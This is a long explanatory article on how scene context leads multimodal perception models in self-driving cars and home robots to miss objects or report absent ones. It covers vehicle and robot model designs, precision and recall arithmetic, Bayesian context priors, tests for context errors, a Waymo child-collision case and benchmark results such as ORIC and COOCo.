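# Contextual misrecognition in self-driving cars and home robots: how scene context misleads multimodal models, and how its safety risks are managed

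## How cars and home robots use multimodal models to see

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that works with more than one kind of data, usually images and text, and sometimes laser or radar measurements or motor commands. Developers of self-driving cars and home robots use these models to identify what is around the machine and, increasingly, to choose how it moves. The models recognise an object partly by its appearance and partly by its *scene context*, which is everything else in the image or sensor record (the place, the other objects, the light, the layout). Context usually helps, but it sometimes misleads the model into overlooking an object that is there or reporting one that isn't. In a moving car or a robot with hands, either mistake can injure someone.

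### From sensor to movement

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h down a residential street and a dog trots out from between two parked vans. The car covers about 14 metres every second, so its software has very little time to react.

Cameras record colour and fine detail, and are the sensors that can tell a red light from a green one. Waymo (2026) explains that the lidar on its newest driverless taxis lights the scene with its own laser beams and builds a three-dimensional "point cloud" from the reflections, so it works in the dark. Radar measures distance, speed and size in all weathers. The taxis also carry microphones that pick up sirens. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars on these taxis, with overlapping views that reach up to 500 metres.

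When a dog moves into a self-driving car's lane, lidar and radar detect something low and moving and measure how far away it is. The car relies largely on the camera image to tell that it is a dog and not a bin bag blowing in the wind. An *object detector*, a model that draws boxes around objects and gives each a class and a confidence score, might output "dog, 0.83". Tracking software links that box to the boxes in the frames before and after, which gives the dog a path and a speed. A prediction model then estimates where the dog could be over the next few seconds. The class affects this estimate because a dog, unlike a bin bag, can double back. The planner picks a path and a speed for the car, the controller turns those into braking and steering, and the cycle repeats. According to Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026), computers in the car do all of this and reach a decision in milliseconds.

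A home robot goes through much the same steps to clear a mug off a table. It typically has cameras in its head and often in its wrists, a way to measure depth, and joint sensors that track the position of its arms. The software finds the mug, estimates which way the handle points, follows the mug as the hand approaches, plans a grasp and sends commands to the motors. The robot moves more slowly than a car and can usually stop safely, though not always, for example if it is holding a pan of hot oil. But it has to touch an open-ended range of objects. It also takes orders in ordinary language. To follow the instruction "Put the medicine away", it has to connect the word "medicine" to a particular bottle. This need is a large part of why robot developers adopted models that process text and images together.

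### Three designs

The older design is a chain of separate modules. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) describes a known weakness of this design, which is that errors accumulate at the interfaces between perception, prediction, planning and control. Scene context enters mainly inside the detector, which computes an object's score from the pixels in and around its bounding box. The detector learns regularities, such as dogs being likelier near pavements, from its training pictures rather than from hand-written rules. How much of the surroundings it receives is partly an engineering choice. One processing stage in Waymo's camera hardware cuts windows of different sizes out of the full image and passes them to the models, according to ServeTheHome's live notes from a chip conference, *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips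 2026* (2026). A tight window would carry less context than a wide one. Whatever the window size, a planner that receives only "dog, 0.83" has no information about how much of that score came from the dog and how much from the street.

Maps also give self-driving cars context. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the company's detailed maps a powerful "prior", an expectation set before the sensor data arrive, and treats them as one more input alongside the sensors.

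In the second design, a *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, advises a conventional driving or robot system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes beside it may be clear, so a system that only checks for free space could drive past, but the VLM can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, uses a VLM more narrowly. Its trucks repeatedly query the model for "emergency vehicles" as they drive, which gives a running estimate of the risk that one is in the scene.

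A vision-language model (VLM) is useful because it considers the whole scene and draws on associations learned from huge collections of pictures and text. Those associations aren't always enough to identify an object. ASCII.jp's *Teslaの「カメラ単体」を否定する理由 Waymoが明かした自動運転の壁と自社製プロセッサー* (2026), a Japanese report on a Waymo keynote, describes a red balloon in front of a traffic light being mistaken for a red light, and adds that Google's Gemini model apparently still can't tell which it is. The balloon's colour and shape may explain the confusion just as well as its position, so the example only suggests that context was the cause. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons* also describes VLMs as too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to drive on their own. At 14 metres a second, that slowness rules them out for emergency braking.

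The third design uses one trained model to turn images into movement. An *end-to-end* driving network takes in raw sensor data and puts out a path or steering commands. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) does the same for a vehicle or robot, but also takes instructions in words. EMMA, a research model that Waymo (2024) built on Gemini, is an early driving example. Its inputs are camera images, a command such as "turn left" and a text record of the car's recent motion, and its output is a series of future positions for the car (Vanhoucke, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*).

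In an end-to-end system, context can affect any step between the camera input and the steering, and the model need not produce a label. An engineer may therefore establish that the car braked late for a dog without finding a stage at which the software misidentified it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons* makes roughly this criticism of pure end-to-end systems, calling them black boxes. NVIDIA (2026) instead criticizes separating perception from planning, which it says can limit how well a system handles new or unusual situations. Each company is promoting the design it recommends, and neither statement includes a test comparing the two designs.

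In practice, developers combine these designs. Waymo trains its driving model end to end, passing error signals back through all its parts, but also has the model output explicit representations of objects and road features that other software can check.

### Which products contain these models

Waymo's cars are the best-documented case of a multimodal model in a deployed vehicle. The company runs about 4,000 vehicles in 11 US cities, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system* (2026). The vehicles are "level 4", meaning they drive with no human backup, but only within an *operational design domain* (ODD), the roads, places, weather and other conditions the company designed them for.

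*Demonstrably Safe AI* divides Waymo's underlying model into three parts. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and handles fast reactions. A "Driving VLM", which Waymo trained using Gemini and then fine-tuned on its own driving data, uses camera images to handle rare or complicated scenes. Both feed a "World Decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) lists text prompts among the model's inputs and "rationales" among its outputs. ServeTheHome's coverage of the chip conference also noted that delay matters most in the fusion stage and that the VLM gets the tasks that can wait.

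The full-size models are too big for a car, so Waymo uses them as "teachers" to train smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour, a process called distillation. Waymo says that the onboard system mirrors the structure of the large one, so the taxi presumably carries a small VLM. None of these accounts gives the size of that VLM, how often it runs, or how far its hints can override the fast path. These details would help readers judge how much harm a misleading scene could do in a Waymo taxi.

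Waymo's newest vehicle, the Ojai, also has a Gemini voice assistant, which is easy to confuse with the Driving VLM. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) describes the assistant as independent of the driving system and without access to real-time driving data. A rider can use it to influence the driving only by asking it to have the car pull over.

Tesla's system is further from this design, and Tesla has published nothing about its internal workings as detailed as Waymo's account. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) groups Tesla with Wayve and Waabi as companies developing end-to-end networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, and ASCII.jp describes Tesla's approach as cameras only. Tesla's release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, in early 2024, described a single end-to-end network for city streets, trained on millions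 of video clips, which replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. The notes show that a model turning images into movement runs in cars that people own, but they don't establish that it handles language.

In 2024, the British company Wayve showed LINGO-2, a research vision-language-action (VLA) model that could drive a car and comment on its driving in words. Wayve's software reaches car buyers through carmakers such as Nissan, which announced in 2025 that it would launch driver assistance using the software in its 2027 financial year.

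Nvidia sells chips and software to carmakers. Its best-known driving project, Alpamayo, is a family of VLA models, simulators and datasets, according to Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026). The latest large model, Alpamayo 2 Super, can produce a path for the vehicle together with a named action such as "yield" or "stop", and can answer questions about a scene filmed by several cameras, according to Nvidia's developer guide. But Nvidia's *What are the best tools for using a large reasoning AV model* (2026) presents the earlier Alpamayo 1.5, which has 10 billion parameters, as a teacher model that stays in the data centre while smaller models distilled from it go into vehicles.

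TechSpot (2026) reported from a trade show in January that Alpamayo would debut in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Nvidia's announcement for that car describes DRIVE AV, a "level 2" driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise at all times. The two statements could both be correct if DRIVE AV contains a model distilled from Alpamayo, but they don't show that it does. It seems safest to count the CLA as a product with Nvidia driving software that may or may not include a VLA.

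For home robots, the documents describe the models in more detail than their use. 1X, a Norwegian-American company, opened orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025 at $20,000, with the first US deliveries planned for 2026. It describes Redwood, the model it developed for the robot, as a vision-language model that carries out tasks such as fetching objects and opening doors. For chores the robot can't do, 1X offered remote operation by its staff. A completed chore is therefore weak evidence of the model's abilities, since a person may have been controlling the robot.

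Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, described its VLA, Helix, in February 2025. A VLM with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second, and a network with 80 million parameters turns the result into movements 200 times a second. Both run on the robot. Waymo's system has a similar split between slow and fast parts, but in Helix the slow part directs the fast part all the time, so a misreading of the scene can affect the hands more directly. In October 2025 Figure announced Figure 03, a robot meant for homes, but the announcement is not a record of household service.

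Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind mainly supply models. In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its VLA π0.5 on robots cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. The model first produces a short verbal subtask, such as picking up a plate, and then the movements for it. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, splits these steps between two models. A VLM plans the task and sends instructions in plain language to a VLA, which moves the robot. Both are research results or developer tools, so they are evidence of what the technology can do in an unfamiliar room but little evidence of what is running in people's homes.

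### Counting the errors

All of these systems can fail to report an object that is there (a *miss*, or false negative) or report one that isn't (an *invented object*, or false positive, which language model researchers call a hallucination). In detectors, the balance between the two errors depends on the *confidence threshold*, the score below which the software discards a report. With a threshold of 0.9, the detector would not report the dog it scored at 0.83.

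Say a set of test images contains 10 animals, and a detector makes 8 reports, of which 2 are false. It has found 6 animals, missed 4 and invented 2. *Precision* is the share of reports that are correct, here 6/8 or 75%. *Recall* is the share of real animals that it found, 6/10 or 60%. The *F1 score* combines the two as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to about 67%. (For boxes, testers also have to decide how well a box must fit the animal before it counts as a find.)

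Suppose raising the threshold removes both inventions but also one of the real finds. The detector now makes 5 reports, all correct, so precision is 100%, recall is 50%, and F1 is again about 67%. But the first setting would make a car brake for animals that aren't there, while the second would make it miss one more real animal and drive towards it. An F1 score is therefore almost useless for judging safety unless the numbers of misses and inventions are given with it.

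A model's confidence score can differ widely from its actual chance of being right. Mammen and colleagues tested five models on questions about driving scenes and measured the average gap between each model's confidence and its accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose VLM, got 42.1% of the answers right on one set of clean images, with a gap of 49.5 percentage points. With artificial glare added, accuracy fell to 29.5% and the gap grew to 63.4 points. If nearly all of that gap is overconfidence, the model's average confidence stayed at around 90% while its accuracy fell by almost a third. A confidence threshold can't catch errors like these, because the wrong answers have scores as high as the right ones.

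## What contextual misrecognition is, and what it is not

Counting how often a model misses objects or reports ones that aren't there doesn't explain why it makes these errors. A car can miss a dog because a van hides it, because the street is dark, or because dogs were so rare in the model's training pictures of similar streets that the model labels it "litter". Only the last of these is *contextual misrecognition*, a recognition error that occurs because the scene led the model to the wrong answer, and that would not have occurred if the same object had been equally visible in a more usual scene.

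The error has two forms. The model can miss an *incongruous object*, meaning one rarely found in that kind of scene, or the scene can lead it to report a typical object that is not there. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each from GPT-5, which missed a train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none.

### A test for it

A tester can identify contextual misrecognition by changing the scene while keeping the object equally visible, then checking whether the model's answer changes. Suppose a model misses a sheep in a city street. The tester moves the sheep into a picture of a field, at the same size, pose, sharpness and brightness, and runs the model again. If the model now reports a sheep, the street caused the miss. When the original error is reporting an object that isn't there, the tester keeps the patch of pixels where the model reported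 it and replaces the surroundings with a place where that object would be unusual. If the model no longer reports the object, the original surroundings caused the error.

The psychologist Irving Biederman made this kind of comparison with people in 1972, long before anyone made it with neural networks. He showed them brief glimpses of photographs, some intact and some cut up and rearranged, and asked them to identify one object in each. They did worse on the rearranged photographs, even when they knew where to look. So people use context too, and it isn't unusual for a machine to do so.

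The best-known early example in machines is a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave pictures of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. The top label for a cow in a pasture was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. The top five labels for cows on a beach included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. The photographs showed different cows, so the example illustrates the error but does not pass the test.

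The same researchers then ran a more systematic experiment with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take pictures when an animal sets them off. They trained a classifier on images from 10 sites in the American Southwest and tested it on the same kinds of animal at those sites and at 9 new ones. It got 19.06% of images wrong at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones. The background probably explains part of this increase, but the experiment doesn't show how much, because lighting and camera angle also differ between sites. When the researchers cropped each image to the animal, which removes most of the background, the error rate still rose from 8.14% at the familiar sites to 19.56% at the new ones.

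Pasting one object into several scenes avoids the problem of different animals but introduces others. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one photograph and moved it around a picture of a living room. The detector had learned to recognise both elephants and living-room furniture. At some positions it detected no elephant, and at one it reported a chair. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the picture. The room was the same at every position, so it can't alone explain why the detector found the elephant in one spot and missed it in another, although the result is often cited as a pure context effect. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest other causes, including the abrupt edges that pasting leaves around an object.

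Later work on street scenes also suggests that position matters. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025), researchers used an image generator to add a robot at random places in street photographs. The detector repeatedly missed the robot in certain regions of a picture but found it in others, and these regions differed between scenes. A fair test of context therefore has to place the object at several positions in both the usual and the unusual scene, and paste it in the same way each time so that any damage from the pasting affects both equally. Xiao and colleagues came close to this in a study of image backgrounds, where they recombined the foregrounds and backgrounds of many photographs. They found that image classifiers could often identify the class from the background alone.

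An error counts as contextual only if the scene makes the wrong answer more probable. A change in the answer when the scene is removed isn't enough. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, showed two models the same objects in the full scene and alone on a grey background, and had them choose each object's name from eight options. Without the background, InternVL's accuracy fell from 91% to 76%, while LLaVA's rose from 62% to 71%. LLaVA's lower accuracy with the background seems more likely to come from distraction by the rest of the picture than from contextual misrecognition, because the seven wrong options were objects typical of other kinds of scene. A kitchen background, for example, should have pointed towards the right answer.

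### How a scene outweighs the pixels

A short calculation shows how this happens. Say a car's camera picks up a dark shape at the edge of a city street at night, and the model has to decide between "deer" and "shadow". It has two sources of information. One is the shape's own pixels. The other is the *context prior*, which is how probable the model takes each answer to be from the scene alone, before it weighs those pixels. Bayes' rule combines them:

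posterior odds = evidence from the pixels × context prior

or, written out,

P(deer | pixels, scene) / P(shadow | pixels, scene) = [P(pixels | deer, scene) / P(pixels | shadow, scene)] × [P(deer | scene) / P(shadow | scene)].

*Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation* (Son, Almutairi and Kusari, 2024) gives the formula for a single object and splits the image into foreground and background. Dividing the formula for the deer by the formula for the shadow gives the odds form above.

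Now put in some numbers, which are invented for illustration. The pixels favour "deer" by 20 to 1, meaning that a deer would produce this shape 20 times as often as a shadow would. In the training pictures of streets like this one, shadows of this general kind outnumbered deer by 1,000 to 1. The posterior odds are

20/1 × 1/1,000 = 1/50,

and odds of 1 to 50 are a probability of 1/51, or about 2%. The pixels favoured the right answer quite strongly, and the model still reports a shadow.

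On a forest road where shadows outnumber deer by only 10 to 1, the same pixels give odds of 2 to 1 for "deer", or 67%. The answer changes although the deer is equally visible, which is what the test is designed to detect. The same arithmetic explains inventions. Suppose a home robot's camera shows a crumpled blanket in a dog's bed. The pixels favour "blanket" over "dog" by 5 to 1, but the bed favours "dog" by 20 to 1. Combined, they give odds of 4 to 1 for "dog", although no dog is there.

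No engineer writes this formula into a neural network. A network learns its own mixture of the two kinds of evidence, and Son and colleagues note that there is no way to make it learn the terms separately. The mixing is visible in an experiment by Rosenfeld and colleagues on a partly hidden cat that a detector had labelled "zebra". Blanking everything outside the cat's bounding box made no difference. When they also blanked the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat". They then filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label became "dog". The cat's own pixels were the same throughout. (Random noise doesn't suggest dogs, of course. The experiment establishes that outside pixels affect the label, not that the meaning of a scene does.)

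Son and colleagues ran a similar test on traffic scenes. In one simulated street, a detector found three of four vehicles, but only one when the road was masked out. Some of that loss may come from how strange a picture looks without a road. As a partial check, they suppressed a different detector's internal signals for the road in real street images, and separately its signals for the sky. Suppressing the road signals reduced detection much more, especially for small vehicles, whose own pixels carry the least information. This fits the odds account well, but closeness could explain some of the difference, since the road touches the vehicles and the sky mostly doesn't.

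The context prior comes from how often things appeared together in the training images, and those counts can be very lopsided. In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) counted 2,209 images in one widely used dataset with skis and a person, and 29 with skis and no person. To find the objects most at risk, they divided a model's average score for an object in images with its usual companion by the average score in images without that companion. A model that gives skis an average of 0.8 beside people and 0.2 elsewhere has a ratio of 4. The ratio is useful for screening a dataset, but a high value doesn't prove a context error, because the two groups of images may differ in other ways. Singh and colleagues give the example of skateboards, which photographers tend to show from similar angles when someone is riding them and from more varied angles when nobody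 is.

### When using context is a fault

It is still reasonable for a model to use context. If deer-like shadows outnumber deer by 1,000 to 1 on the streets where the car drives, 2% is the correct probability, because about one in 51 dark shapes that look like this one will be a deer. A model that ignored the scene would also report a deer for most of the other 50. Context also lets a detector identify a distant car from a handful of pixels, and InternVL's loss of 15 points without backgrounds gives some idea of how much it helps. Singh and colleagues point out that remedies can't simply remove context, because it is useful.

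A model's use of context becomes a fault in two situations. The first is a mismatch between training and use. If the car moves to a suburb beside a forest, where shadows outnumber deer by only 20 to 1, the right probability for the same pixels is 50%, but a model that has kept its old prior still gives 2%. The mismatch can be there from the start, because training pictures are rarely a fair sample of the world. Beery and colleagues point out that photographers favour well-lit subjects in the middle of the frame. People also have little reason to photograph an empty verge at night in case a deer appears.

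In the second situation, the scene outweighs clear pixels. Suppose the deer stands in full headlights, ten metres away, and the pixel evidence favours "deer" by a million to 1. Even if the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against a deer, the combined odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of one. If the model still reports a shadow, it is giving the scene more weight than any plausible frequency of deer would justify. Son and colleagues suggest how training could cause this. Roads fill much of a driving image and look much the same everywhere, so a network may learn them sooner and more easily than the varied objects on them. The conjecture is reasonable, but their masking experiments don't test it.

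A well-calibrated model can still miss a deer. It may correctly estimate a 2% chance of a deer and answer "shadow" when a deer is there. This is contextual misrecognition under the definition, because the answer is wrong and the model would have answered correctly in a different scene. A better estimate of the prior wouldn't fix it. Whether to brake for a 2% chance of a deer depends on the consequences of being wrong, and a planner can't take those into account if the recognition software passes on only the word "shadow".

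### Why more frames may not help

A car's cameras record many frames a second, and the other frames would correct a mistake in one if each supplied independent evidence. For example, three independent frames of the deer, each favouring "deer" by 20 to 1, would together favour it by 8,000 to 1. With a context prior of 1,000 to 1 against "deer", the resulting odds would be 8 to 1 in favour, or a probability of 89%.

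Consecutive frames show nearly the same dark shape beside nearly the same kerb, so a second frame adds very little information. Software that decides frame by frame also applies the prior again each time. Over three frames, it gets "shadow" three times, or averages the probabilities for "deer" and still gets about 2%. Multiplying the three probabilities as though they were independent would be worse, because it would count the scene three times and put the odds against a deer at 125,000 to 1.

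Statistics has a standard formula for this. If n errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With a correlation of 0.9, averaging ten frames reduces the variance by 9%, and averaging a million reduces it by 10%. Even these figures overstate the benefit, because the formula describes errors that scatter around the right answer, and averaging doesn't reduce a constant bias towards "shadow".

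In Beery and colleagues' camera-trap study, each trigger produced between one and five images, about a second apart. At the new sites, the classifier got 41.04% of single images wrong. Using the most confident prediction from each sequence lowered the error to 34.53%. In 28.69% of sequences, the classifier got every image wrong. If the errors had been independent, it would have got both images in a pair wrong about 17% of the time, and all five images in a full sequence wrong about 1% of the time. Part of the gap comes from sequences with only one image, and a bush in front of a coyote persists from frame to frame just as the background does. Still, repeated images from a fixed camera clearly reduced the error much less than they would have if the errors had been independent.

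Extra frames help when they add new information, but by the time they arrive the car has less room to stop. For example, the deer may step off the dark verge onto pale concrete, or the car may get close enough for the image to show clearly what the animal is.

### Errors that look similar

*Occlusion* means that something blocks the view of all or part of the object. The missing pixels would make the object just as hard to see in any other scene. Occlusion and contextual misrecognition often occur together, because a half-hidden object leaves weak pixel evidence and so gives the context prior more influence. Rosenfeld and colleagues tried to separate them by pasting an object at different positions in 29 pictures and checking how often it disturbed the detector's reports of *other* objects. With a fairly loose standard for counting a report as unchanged, at least one report changed at 20.6%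 of the positions. The figure fell to 4.5% when they kept only positions where the pasted object covered none of the others. Overlap therefore probably caused much of the apparent effect at a distance, though it didn't cause all of it.

Poor light can affect recognition in two ways. It weakens the pixel evidence, perhaps from 20 to 1 down to 2 to 1, and the resulting error would recur with the same object in any equally dark scene. Light is also part of the scene context. A model might have learned that children are rare on streets at night and so discount the evidence of a child in plain view under a lamp. To separate these effects, a tester has to keep the object equally visible and vary only what the lighting suggests about the time and place.

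A model can also fail on an object because its training never included that class. If no training picture contained a capybara, the model won't report one correctly even on a riverbank. An out-of-place object belongs to a class the model usually recognises, which makes the error harder to notice. Acharya, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues*, tried to find out-of-place objects by looking for low confidence, a method that others had used successfully for unfamiliar ones. It scored 0.043 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They scored 0.980 by predicting each object's label twice, once from its box alone and once with its neighbours taken into account, and flagging any large disagreement. This method is similar to the change-the-scene test, but it runs inside the software.

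In a deliberate attack, someone alters an image or an object to fool the model. In the classic version, a computer searches for changes too small for a person to notice. Rosenfeld and colleagues caused errors without such a search, by sliding an ordinary object across an ordinary picture. Contextual misrecognition and deliberate attacks can overlap, because a saboteur could arrange a misleading backdrop to cause an error.

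Finally, the car may recognise everything correctly and still drive badly. This is a planning error, and it can be very hard to tell from a recognition failure when observing the car from outside.

### Hard cases

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes a queue of five vehicles waiting at a stop sign in clear daylight. The girl got out of the last one, moved towards its front, and ran across the road between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. She reported minor injuries. (The federal road safety regulator describes the SUV as double-parked. NTSB has it stopped in the queue.)

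The published evidence suggests that this was a case of occlusion rather than a recognition failure. Waymo said, in a statement quoted in KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026), that the car detected the girl as soon as she emerged and braked to under 6 mph before contact. If so, changing the scene while keeping her equally visible would have made no difference, because there was little or nothing of her to see until she emerged. The claim about detection is Waymo's own, and the NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause. The car's logs could settle the matter. If they showed a longer delay between the first clear view of the girl and the first report of a pedestrian than in similar cases elsewhere, context would again be a possible cause.

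NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an investigation into whether the car used appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, which is a question about planning rather than recognition. The school, crossing guard and line of waiting cars correctly suggested that a hidden child was more likely. If the car was at fault, it may have made too little use of this context when choosing its speed. Waymo disputes that the car did badly, and KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports the company's estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. That estimate compares reactions after she appeared, so it doesn't show whether the car's earlier speed was appropriate.

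A detector may report a life-size person in an advertisement on the side of a bus as a pedestrian. This is an invented object, and the bus seems to be involved, but it isn't contextual misrecognition because the picture itself looks like a person. If it were cut out and placed on a pavement, where pedestrians are common, the detector would still report a person. Paying more attention to the scene would have helped, since people on the flat side of a bus are nearly always printed there. But a model that learned this rule too well could dismiss a real person standing in front of the bus, which would be a contextual error.

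A dog-shaped toy in a kennel is a harder case, because a report of "dog" could come from the toy's appearance, from the kennel, or from both. Suppose the pixels favour "dog" over "toy" by only 2 to 1 and the kennel favours "dog" by 50 to 1, giving combined odds of 100 to 1 for "dog". On a toy-shop shelf that favours "toy" by 50 to 1, the same pixels give 25 to 1 for "toy". The answer changes, so the kennel caused the error. If the toy is so lifelike that the pixels favour "dog" by 1,000 to 1, the model reports a dog in the kennel and, at 20 to 1, on the shelf as well. The kennel made the model more confident, but the toy's appearance was enough to cause the error. If a live puppy is on that shelf instead, and the pixels favour "dog" by 20 to 1, the combined odds are 5 to 2 for "toy". This mistake is more dangerous when a robot has been told to put the toys away in a box, because it could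 put the puppy in too.

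## How much scene context changes what models recognise

The odds used above for deer, blankets and toy dogs are invented. Three recent studies measured how much context matters in real models by varying it while keeping other things constant. Li and colleagues asked about different objects in the same photograph. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues, 2025) kept the scene and replaced one object in it. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) kept the object and replaced the scene, which comes closest to the test for contextual misrecognition. All three started from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined and named the objects.

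### Asking about a different object

Li and colleagues began with a pilot that used 50 yes-or-no questions from an older test called POPE. Of these, 25 were about objects that were in the picture and 25 were about objects that weren't. They then kept each picture and its correct answer but asked about a different object, one whose presence or absence clashed with what the scene suggested. For a baseball field, they replaced a question about a bat with one about a large vehicle that was also in the picture. For a rural scene with a cow, they replaced a question about a truck with one about a sheep, which was also absent but more plausible there.

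Four VLMs, including GPT-5, had F1 scores of 96 to 100 on the original questions but only 58 to 61 on the new ones. These scores average the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so guessing would give about 50. Li and colleagues argue that visual difficulty can't explain the drop, because the pictures were identical. But the questions asked about different objects, and the vehicle may have been further away than the bat or partly hidden. The researchers also chose the new objects by hand, and with only 50 questions a score can easily be off by 7 points or more. An error of that size wouldn't explain a drop of nearly 40 points, but the pilot is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

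The full benchmark, ORIC-Bench, has 2,000 questions about 1,000 pictures. Software chose the objects to ask about. To find out-of-place objects, Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 a list of the larger objects in a picture, without the picture, and asked whether a certain smaller object would be there too. They kept the objects for which GPT-5 wrongly answered no. To find absent objects that seem to fit the scene, they used CLIP, which scores how well a phrase matches a picture, and picked the absent objects that best matched a similar-looking picture. They checked 300 questions by hand and found 6 faulty ones. Of the other 294, they judged the clash with the scene to be strong in 169 and borderline in 125.

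Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small and openly available model, had the highest F1 of the 18 VLMs, at 79.6, just ahead of GPT-5 at 78.6. Both had scored between 88 and 89 on POPE, so their scores fell by 8 to 10 points, about a quarter of the drop in the pilot. Li and colleagues also tested two open-vocabulary detectors, which search a picture for the objects a user names. These scored about 72, down from 85 and 87.

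Models with similar F1 scores made very different errors:

| Model | Present objects missed | Absent objects invented |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29% | 13% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% | 15% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 19% | 32% |
| GLM-4V-9B | 62% | 8% |
| OWLv2 (detector) | 37% | 19% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (detector) | 8% | 45% |

(For GPT-5, the 13% follows from its overall recall and its share of "yes" answers. A separate figure in the study implies 11%, which doesn't fit the other two.)

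These error rates include mistakes that the models would have made with any object. To measure how much the choice of object mattered, Li and colleagues repeated the test with objects picked at random. GPT-5 missed 18% of the random present objects and 28% of the out-of-place ones. It wrongly reported seeing 4% of the random absent objects and 16% of the absent ones that the scene suggested. Misses rose by about half, and false sightings quadrupled. Context probably didn't cause all of the extra false sightings. CLIP may rank "sheep" highly for a picture of a cow because the animals look alike, and that resemblance could confuse a model in any setting.

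Object size may also explain some of the misses, but recall was lower in ORIC-Bench than in POPE within each size group. The method for finding out-of-place objects considered only the smaller half of the objects in each picture. Small objects make up 45% of ORIC-Bench and 28% of POPE, while large objects make up 14% of ORIC-Bench and 37% of POPE. GPT-5 found 68% of small objects in ORIC-Bench and 78% in POPE. Its recall was 72% and 88% for medium objects, and 84% and 94% for large ones.

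These figures allow a rough estimate of how much size matters. With the sizes in POPE, GPT-5's recall averages about 88%. With the same recall for each size but ORIC-Bench's mix of sizes, it would be

0.448 × 78.2 + 0.412 × 88.5 + 0.140 × 94.3 ≈ 85%.

Its recall in ORIC-Bench averages about 72%. The mix of sizes therefore explains about 3 of the 16 points lost, or about a fifth, and the same calculation for Qwen3-VL-8B gives a similar share. This is probably an underestimate, because two "medium" objects can differ sixteenfold in area, so the medium objects in ORIC-Bench may still be smaller than those in POPE. The comparison also doesn't control for how much of each object is hidden. Even so, size seems unlikely to explain most of the drop.

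### Putting a different object in the scene

Merlo and colleagues started with 1,862 photographs of ordinary places such as kitchens, offices and car parks. They erased one object from each and had an image generator paint a different kind of object, of similar real-world size, in the same spot. The substitutes suited the place well, moderately or badly. In one office, a large piece of ham replaced a laptop. The researchers measured fit by how closely a language database relates the words for the object and the place. As a control, they also replaced the original object with another of the same kind, such as a different laptop. The full set has 18,395 images.

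They then gave six VLMs the position of the object and asked for its name. The models' average accuracy was about 80% for both the original objects and repainted ones of the same kind, about 50% for substitutes that suited the scene, and about 40% for substitutes that suited it moderately or badly.

Only part of the drop from 80% to 40% can be attributed to context. Merlo and colleagues report that one model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, named 83.7% of the original objects, 51.8% of the well-fitting substitutes and 37.6% of the badly fitting ones. Its accuracy therefore fell 32 points even when the substitutes belonged in the scene. These substitutes were probably less familiar or had several possible names, and the scoring was strict enough to reject "truck" for a car. Repainting seems a less likely cause, because the model did slightly better on repainted objects of the same kind than on the originals.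 The further 14-point drop between well-fitting and badly fitting substitutes is a better estimate of the effect of context, although those groups also contain different objects.

A check on unedited photographs gave a similar figure. For the VISIONS set of indoor pictures, photographers placed real objects either where they belonged or out of place. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B named 37.9% of the objects that belonged and 22.7% of those out of place, a gap of about 15 points.

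Merlo and colleagues also covered parts of their pictures with random noise. Averaged over the models, covering the scene improved accuracy on badly fitting objects, which suggests that the scene had been distracting the models. But LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B's accuracy on these objects barely changed with the heaviest noise over the scene, going from 37.6% to 37.7%. Moderate noise over the scene raised its accuracy on the original objects from 83.7% to 88.9%, even though the scene should have been helping there. Leaving only the object uncovered also shows the model where to look, which could help with any object.

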